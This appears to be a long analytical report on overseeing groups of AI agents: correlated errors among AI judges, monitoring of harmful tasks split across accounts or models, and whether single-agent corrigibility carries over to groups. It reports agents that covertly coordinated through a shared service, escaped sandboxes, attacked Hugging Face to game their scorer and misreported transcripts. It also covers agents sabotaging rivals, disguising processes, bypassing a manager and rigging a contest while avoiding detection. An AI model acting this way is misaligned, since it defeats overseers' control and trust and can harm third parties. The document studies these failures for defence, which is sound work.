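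Discussion among overseers can also make them less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes panels of AI judges that read a debate and then discussed it. The researchers had given some judges a true background belief and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

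When copies of the same model did not have to agree, those in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the accuracy of panels of copies. The instructions for the mixed panels also assigned varied personas, so the gain may not come entirely from using different models.

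### Whether safety techniques fail together

Developers often hope that one safety technique will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour.

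Collusion is a possible failure of all four techniques that use AI systems to supervise or assist others in training: debate, AI feedback, iterated amplification and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai don't treat it as a possible failure of training on human feedback alone, or of representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They leave the question open for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

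The easiest techniques to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weaker supervisors) share nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which could fool representation engineering. Collusion between debaters would not affect representation engineering, because it works on a model's internal representations. But both are vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere.

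Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument and call them exploratory. Their analysis doesn't provide a correlation for the formulas above, because two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. But it is a reason to combine AI overseers with a different kind of check, such as activation probes, before adding another AI overseer.

### Different models, rewards and human checks

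Choosing AI overseers from different companies, an obvious remedy for shared errors, made little difference in tests by Hossain and colleagues. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Differences in ability mattered much more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and smaller, openly available ones. Adding five of the smaller judges to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

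The effect on accuracy was less impressive. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel did best, with 71.3%. The small judges were independent but wrong about a third of the time, so they would stop a lot of good work if a single objection were enough to stop it.

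A low correlation among judges' votes can also make a panel look more independent than it is. When Hossain and colleagues altered labels so that a subgroup of judges with the same bias failed together, the overall correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

Another reply is to reward overseers for exposing faults. In the game that Kenton and colleagues designed, two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, compete for reward. Whatever Bob gains Alice loses, so they have no reason to collude if each pursues only its own reward. When Alice was trained without Bob, it soon learned to win high rewards from the judge with wrong answers, so its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.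 Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice because on some tasks nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

But the critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early experiments, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit solved this, but it also cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They tested only maths problems. Also, a reward cannot make Bob point out a mistake that neither copy recognises.

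Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants judged debates in which one side's case contained a cognitive bias. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, 119 (63%) sided with the biased debater. Of the eight who did, only two sided with that debater, but eight people are too few to show that training judges to look for inconsistencies would help.

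Human spot checks are most useful for testing whether the overseers' errors are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty. Three overseers with identical blind spots all miss the same ten faults, so about 1.1% of the work they approve is faulty. A person who rechecks 100 randomly chosen approvals has roughly a 67% chance of finding at least one fault. If the overseers' errors were independent, that chance would be only about 1%. Finding even one fault would therefore be strong evidence against independence, but the check works only if the person can recognise the faults.

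Other uses of human checks have less support. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose how to combine the judges' votes. In their strictest test, this improved precision by 0.12 percentage points, which may be chance. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a more selective approach, which checks approvals against evidence when the risk of shared error is high, even if the judges strongly agree.

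When people cannot judge the work unaided, their confidence may help show which of their verdicts to trust. Human judges in the debate experiments were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but 75.0% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgements, so most cases would still need another check.

### What carries over to misuse

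A reviewer deciding whether a long exchange about chemistry would help a poisoner needs the same kind of help as someone judging a difficult proof. One AI system could pick out the two messages in a hundred that matter and explain what they make possible. Another could argue that any textbook contains the same steps. The reviewer could then check both claims. Google already uses a simple version of this, without the opposing argument, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash examines prompts that are hard for a probe to classify.

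Debate is much less helpful for finding out what a user intends. In earlier experiments, debate gave better results than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see and could quote the passage that settled the question. When a user hides the purpose of a request, neither the debaters nor a probe has that information. The judge would learn only which story about the user sounds more plausible, however long two honest models argued.

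Correlated errors are also more dangerous when an attacker is looking for them. Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured on a different task. If an attacker finds a typical request that the first overseer misses, the second will also miss it about 60% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. An overseer that works differently, like the probe that Anthropic combines with a text classifier, therefore adds more protection than a second classifier that makes similar errors. Similarly, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the testers who attack a system's safeguards separate from the team that builds them, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

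### When the agents serve different people

Critics can still settle questions of fact when agents serve different people. If one agent sells a car to another, a critic can point out that the seller's agent misstated the mileage. But the critic cannot find a correct price in the same way, because the buyer and seller want different things and both may accept any price within a range.

The sepsis experiment contains a similar conflict. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. A critic can show that a program misses patients or that it overspends. But if one agent represented the patients and another represented the hospital's accountants, no critic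 could show which compromise was correct. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's compromise as their target. That makes sense for a team with one client, but it doesn't give two clients a reason to accept it.

Adding judges doesn't remove this difficulty. In Kohli's experiment, a hundred people had labelled each item, often disagreeing, and the most common label counted as correct. A model was therefore counted as wrong even when it agreed with a large minority. That may be a reasonable rule for judging what a sentence means, but in a dispute over how two farms should share a river, the people affected would first have to agree to let a majority of judges decide. If the judges were AI systems that all leaned towards the same compromise, their agreement would be no evidence that the compromise was fair.

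## Monitoring and access limits when a harmful task is divided up

A monitor in AI control only has to decide whether an action is dangerous enough to stop, which is a narrower job than an overseer's task of judging whether a piece of work is good. Together with limits on access, this makes AI control look like the most general of the four families of tools. A coding agent that can read web pages but cannot send anything out cannot publish malware, whether a user told it to or it came up with the idea itself.

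But someone still has to recognise the dangerous action or decide in advance which permissions are too risky. When people or agents divide a harmful task into parts, every part may look harmless and need only ordinary permissions.

### Defences against users and against models

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues set out one set of defences against malicious users and another against misaligned models, which makes the plan useful for checking how general these tools are.

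| Defence | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Look for attempts to get dangerous help | Look for dangerous actions by the model |
| Access limits | Check who users are and what they want the model for | Give each agent only the permissions its task requires |
| Response to an alarm | Refuse, end the conversation or switch to a weaker model | Replace the action, investigate the model or shut it down |
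| Test of the defences | Testers play a malicious user | Testers prompt or train the model to attempt harm |

Both sets of defences share many tools, including layered monitors, logs, narrow permissions and alarms for unusual activity. Narrow permissions may work better for AI agents than for employees, because agents do more specialised work. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could manage with read-only internet access and a short list of sites it may write to, which would be impractical for a human programmer.

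Other defences work against a malicious user or a model with harmful aims, but not both. A company can learn something about a user from proof of identity, but not about a model's aims. Confining a model to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, does little against a user who only wants information, because the model's answer has to leave the sandbox anyway.

Cutting off a user is also easier than cutting off an agent. Ending a conversation rarely puts anyone in danger, but an agent may be running something that needs constant attention. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, blocking its next action isn't enough, because something else has to steer.

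An AI monitor might itself be misaligned and collude with the model it watches. Shah and colleagues suggest testing for this by slightly altering real records so that they contain bad behaviour, then checking whether the monitor reports it. Such collusion has to be very consistent to succeed. If a monitor reported only a random half of all bad actions, ten in a row would go unreported only about one time in a thousand.

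### What one monitor can see

A monitor may examine a message, a session (one continuous conversation), an account, an agent or a group of agents. These units overlap, since one account can run many agents and one agent can work through many sessions. Harm can be obvious in one unit even when it is absent from every smaller unit inside it.

Suppose a harmful task has five parts, A to E, each of which also has honest uses. A service has ten million honest users, and in any month each of them has a 5% chance of asking for each part, independently of the others. About 500,000 honest users then ask for part A, so an alarm for that part alone would be useless. About 25,000 ask for both A and B, and 1,250 ask for A, B and C. Only about three ask for all five:

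10,000,000 × 0.05^5 ≈ 3

A monitor that tracks all of an account's requests could therefore find someone who uses that account to request all five parts, with very few false alarms. In practice there would be more false alarms, because people who need one part for their work often need the others too. A professional security tester might need all five every week.

If five accounts each request one part of a harmful task, each account looks like those of many honest users. Monitoring the whole service doesn't solve this by itself, because honest users request every part all the time and the monitor would always find all five somewhere. The monitor also needs evidence that links these particular accounts, such as a shared target.

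### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a fuller account of the hackers who divided their campaign among separate copies of Claude. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

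Each copy of Claude received a technical job, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. These jobs looked legitimate because security firms do the same for their clients. The attackers' own software tracked the whole attack and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

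The group avoided detection long enough to start the campaign, but its sustained activity eventually triggered an alarm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic determined the operation's extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on earlier warnings and better ways to investigate large, distributed operations.

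Anderson cites the campaign as a case in which monitoring failed because the attackers had divided the task. That is a fair description of its early stages, but Anthropic did catch the group, through a pattern over time rather than any one job. The case is therefore better evidence about what to monitor than about whether monitoring works. Monitoring single sessions might also have caught the attackers, because they used Claude to divide up the attacks, so some sessions may have contained much more of the plan than others.

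Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so its records would not show any jobs they may have given to another company's model.

### Combinations of safe models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had described this blind spot more than a year earlier in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They tested whether two models together could do harm that neither could do alone. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, refused, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, usually failed. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, with Claude doing only work that was harmless in itself.

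This pair showed the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B, another weak model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude's help. And GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the programs. Still, dividing the task without a second model hardly helped any model and made some worse, so combining models did matter.

Claude did nothing in this experiment that Anthropic would have objected to, so better alignment would not have prevented the harm. A probe for malicious requests would have found none. Even a monitor that linked every account at Anthropic would have covered only the harmless half of the work. Jones and colleagues concluded that developers should test their models in combination with others and repeat the tests whenever a new model comes out.

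The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem remains. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued that most tests of misuse were either so easy that weak models could pass them or so mild that safe models did not refuse. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of them when asked directly. When a weak model split the questions into parts and combined the answers, the figure rose to as much as 51%, though some of that was luck because the questions were multiple-choice.

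Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues concluded that no monitor can detect this kind of misuse by checking one prompt at a time. They proposed keeping a record of each user's past questions and answers, and blocking the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. One of their examples is a scheme to get remote jobs under false identities. Requests for help with a cover letter or an interview question are ordinary, so a monitor can detect the fraud only by comparing many of them.

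*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats divided tasks as one of two standard threats, the other being a single openly harmful request. According to the paper, an agent working through a divided task typically does smaller harms, such as collecting login details, several requests before the final one. In the five-part example, part C might be suspicious enough to stop even if nobody knows what it is for, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time could prevent the final harm without recognising it.

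### The attack on Hugging Face

People divided up the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents formed a group without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal service, and some discovered they could use it to leave notes for one another.

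METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

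Many of these agents had impossible tasks. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI notes that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

The agents were well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the first agent. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

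The incident shows that agents can coordinate when they are supposed to work alone. It does not show that monitoring fails with groups of agents, because most of the relevant monitors were not running. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests because it was focused on coding work inside the company.

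Ordinary network security was running and raised alarms. After the first, on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. After the second, on 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board a day later. The third alarm came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

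These dates qualify Anderson's account, in which OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. Some staff had seen the board, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know that it existed or what it meant. An earlier alarm would not have helped much if people had reacted to it the same way.

OpenAI has since checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the agents. It reports that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In early experiments, a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested. Both safeguards can work on one agent at a time, so these results are evidence that single-system tools can stop a group. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made these checks, and METR's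 investigation did not cover them.

Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misrepresented some of what the agent had done, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Logs are still safer where agents cannot reach them.

The access limits failed in two ways. The agents had to exploit previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, which is a familiar security problem. But they needed only permission to install software to leave each other notes. No agent had more access than its task seemed to require, so someone who checked each agent's permissions separately could have approved them all. Together, though, those permissions connected 1,200 agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart.

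Most of OpenAI's changes extend tools it already had. It is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, restricting or replacing shared services, and monitoring written reasoning in many more settings. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It is also developing a group-level control that would stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once.

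### Linking accounts

When the parts of a task are in different accounts, a monitor has to find out which accounts belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that connects conversations by their content:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another program converts the conversation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and adds it to the most similar cluster of earlier conversations. If none is similar enough, it starts a new cluster.
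3. If the request is very suspicious, or if enough moderately suspicious ones have collected in the cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, while a cluster needs its five highest scores to add up to 2. Five related requests that score 0.45 each would not trigger a review separately, but they would together, because their scores add up to 2.25. Clustering also saves time. If a million earlier conversations are grouped into a thousand clusters, the program compares each new request with a thousand clusters instead of a million conversations.

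Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the linked monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations. A standard monitor that checked each conversation separately caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The linked monitor caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because attackers reused similar prompts across several accounts.

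The standard monitor transferred only after adaptation. It still provides the scores, but the clusters and the joint review are new. It is unclear how well the combination would work on a real service. The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and its advantage over the standard monitor shrank as the proportion of harmless conversations grew. Large services probably have a far higher proportion.

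### Privacy and sharing between companies

A monitor of this kind can work without identifying account owners, but it has to store conversations and compare them across users. Shah and colleagues list the information a misuse monitor could use, including a single prompt, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. They warn that using some of these sources reduces privacy, and that the concern grows when human reviewers see more details.

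Mistakes can also affect more people at once. If 30 students do the same security exercise, their similar, mildly suspicious requests could end up in one cluster. Banning every account in it would punish the whole class. A company could respond more gently by asking for proof of identity or switching the accounts to a weaker model while someone investigates.

Identity checks would also make it harder for one person to open many accounts, which would help any monitor that keeps a record of each user. Shah and colleagues point to banks, which have to verify their customers' identities. American banks also have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. When customers began splitting up large sums to avoid these reports, lawmakers made that a crime. A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI, because people have many honest reasons to divide their work into small requests.

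No company can see every part of the task if an attacker uses several providers. The Hugging Face incident shows how companies can connect their evidence, but also that they may do so late. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Both companies' investigations had also found the same outside account.

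The two companies needed to compare only a few credentials and names, not their customers' conversations. This kind of sharing reveals little private information, but it works only after an attack has left traces. To find five harmless-looking parts at five companies before an attack, the companies would have to compare ordinary requests, including those of the many honest people who ask for the same things. They would still miss any part the attacker gave to a model on a private computer, as anyone could have done with the weaker models Jones and colleagues tested.

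## What tests of one model say about a group of agents

Checking each agent's permissions separately would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents could reach one another. Developers take a similar risk whenever they test one copy of a model and then run hundreds, so they need to know which good results from testing one copy also hold for the group.

### When a safety property composes

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. For a property P and agents A₁ to Aₙ:

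if P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ) all hold, then P(group) holds

One counterexample is enough to show that a property does not compose.

If every agent obeys a ban on a particular act, the group usually does too, because a group can act only through its members. For example, if no agent ever sends an email, the group never sends one. Limits on totals usually don't extend to the group in this way, since 100 agents that each keep to a limit of $100 a day can together spend $10,000 a day.

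A group of agents can keep running even if every agent in it obeys shutdown commands. Suppose ten agents run an online shop, and each stops at once when the operator tells it to. Each also checks every minute whether the others are running and restarts any that are not, which is an ordinary way to keep a service going when programs crash. If the operator stops one agent every two minutes, another agent restarts it before the next is stopped, so at least nine are always running. A tester who examined any one of these agents alone would see it stop on command and record a pass.

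*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists conditions for corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and lets people switch it off. One condition is that any sub-agents or successors the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. This condition doesn't quite rule out what happens in the shop, because each restarted agent would stop again if told to.

This can be prevented by a rule that no agent may restart one that an authorised person has stopped. If every agent follows this rule and also stops when told, the operator can shut down the whole group by telling each agent to stop. Tests of individual agents can therefore sometimes show how the group will behave, if they check how each agent acts towards the others. The operator still needs a complete list of the agents, since a copy she doesn't know about will never receive the command.

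### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own and no agent restarts another. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016), which models a single agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is.

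Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the agent waits and the person always decides correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The agent waits because it is unsure about the action and she can judge it more reliably.

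Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. In the model, she approves an action worth u points with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues show that it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5 points. If it expects more, it acts without asking, and if it expects less, it switches itself off.

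The group version has two agents and one overseer. All three receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the other believes. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate.

An agent is individually corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by any other option when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice, and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by any other option.

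In the paper's main example, each agent controls one of a firm's two advertising campaigns, and a manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 points and the other's −0.48, with σ and β again equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with the first agent's number first.

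| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When either agent is off, the other gets a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from bypassing the manager, so both pass the individual test. When both are on and waiting, the first can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by bypassing her. The second then gets 0.10 if it also bypasses her and 0.03 if it waits. In the only equilibrium, both agents bypass the manager. Each agent acts first because waiting would let her run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

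Agents that are each corrigible alone stay corrigible in a group of any size if their effects on payoffs add together. The other agents' actions then change the payoff of each of an agent's options by the same amount, so the agent's ranking of those options stays the same.

But if the combined payoff differs even slightly from the sum of the separate ones, an agent that waits when alone may act in a group. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15 points. An agent that expects 0.4 points from its own campaign waits when it is alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent is already acting, the first agent's campaign adds 0.55 points, so it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures with several other ways of combining payoffs.

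The manager's mistakes also matter. If she always picked the best available option, waiting would never be worse than acting, whatever the other agent did. Better human oversight can therefore make a group more corrigible without changing the agents.

The outcome can also depend on what the agents expect of each other. An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper gives the example of two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets 6 points, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Unlike in the main model, each nation here has its own payoff.

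Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied narrower, two-agent cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. In one case, they worked out what an agent defending against an adversary must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible.

These proofs are about ideal agents, whereas language models don't calculate equilibria and can usually talk to one another. The proofs rule out a guarantee that a group will behave as well as its members, but only experiments can show how often groups of real models behave worse.

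### A consultancy made of agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. All 12 tasks set profit against ethics. Ten are based on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies, and in these a consultancy has to write a business proposal. In the other two, a software team has to write a program. One program recommends news articles from a collection in which false stories attract more views, and the other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, as in the later experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues.

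In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. A language model then scored the proposal for business value and ethics, and the researchers converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1. "Ethics" means following Anthropic's constitution, its published standards for how its Claude models should behave. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished program and measured results such as the share of false articles it recommended.

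Most of the results are for Claude Opus 4.1. On average, its teams scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues describe an especially sharp contrast when a bank asked for ways to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business value. It refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business value. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and included a plan to minimise regulators' scrutiny.

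When the profitable proposal is also the harmful one, a system can raise its business score just by being willing to write it, so the team's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it was better at business.

Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics or law.

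The emails help explain how a team of mostly careful agents can produce a harmful proposal. Agents that raised ethical concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues later left them out of the conversation. The willing agents then finished the work. If ten agents each independently refuse a task nine times in ten, the chance that at least one goes along with it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A 90% refusal rate in a test of one agent may offer little protection in a group if other agents can work around a refusal. If ten agents each independently refused a proposal 90% of the time, the chance that at least one would agree to it would be about 65%. The true figure is probably lower because copies of one model don't decide independently, but one willing agent is enough to keep a proposal from being dropped.

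On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a teammate to approve it. The teammate had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

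Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and various lines of communication. Team structure made little difference, and the most important factor was how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

The choice of model mattered much more. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers had specifically tested its safety as an agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

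| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, a better model almost eliminated the difference between the team and its members. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both teams and single agents by about 0.21, so the difference remained.

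These results support the view that improving individual models improves groups, but they also show that tests of single agents can reveal little about a group. In the consultancy, single agents' ethics scores hardly changed between the two models, perhaps because they were already high, while teams' scores rose by about half the scale. Someone who tested only single agents on these tasks would have seen almost no reason to prefer Opus 4.5.

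Not every model showed this difference. Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini was much more effective alone than in teams, because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also scored the OpenAI models against OpenAI's published standards and found differences in only some scenarios.

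### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model may lack the variety that teams of people usually have. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch of the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several agents in different runs titled theirs "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

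Unlike identical story titles, identical demands on a shared resource can do harm. In another experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one job per 20,500 requests. A single agent doing the same would probably have got its jobs accepted, and a tester might have counted its persistence as a strength.

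The agents also settled on the same strategy in a repeated game where everyone does best by cooperating but each player is tempted to cheat. Although they could talk to one another, they all cheated at the same time, which lowered all their scores.

A tester can predict some of this without assembling a group. They would have found the popular branch name by giving one model the same prompt 30 times and counting the different answers, and they would have foreseen the overloaded queue by multiplying one agent's request rate by the number of agents. They could not have predicted either problem from an average failure rate.

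Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on models from different companies. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict when each faithfully follows its user's instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies worked on separate machines with access to a fourth, which held the program. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

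All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own programs as harmless system tools or as another agent's work. An ordinary test, with one agent and one program to translate, could not have shown this behavior because there would have been no other agents to sabotage.

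How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a person to step in.

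The 98% figure understates how forcefully Mythos 5 acted. In some runs, one copy locked out the others and only later restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic concluded that more capable models were not necessarily more cooperative and could take forceful action faster. An operator who cares about damage during a run would need to count lockouts as well as final outcomes.

In some of the truces, the agents also decided matters that belonged to the users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one run, the agent that had to use the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. Each agent's concession was reasonable, but none of the three users had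 approved the outcome.

### Facts divided among four agents

Groups can make worse decisions than their members even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Bea. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows one fact in favour of Bea that the others don't know. Each agent sees three points for Ann and one for Bea, but together they know of four for Bea. They will choose correctly only if they share what they know and take one another's information seriously.

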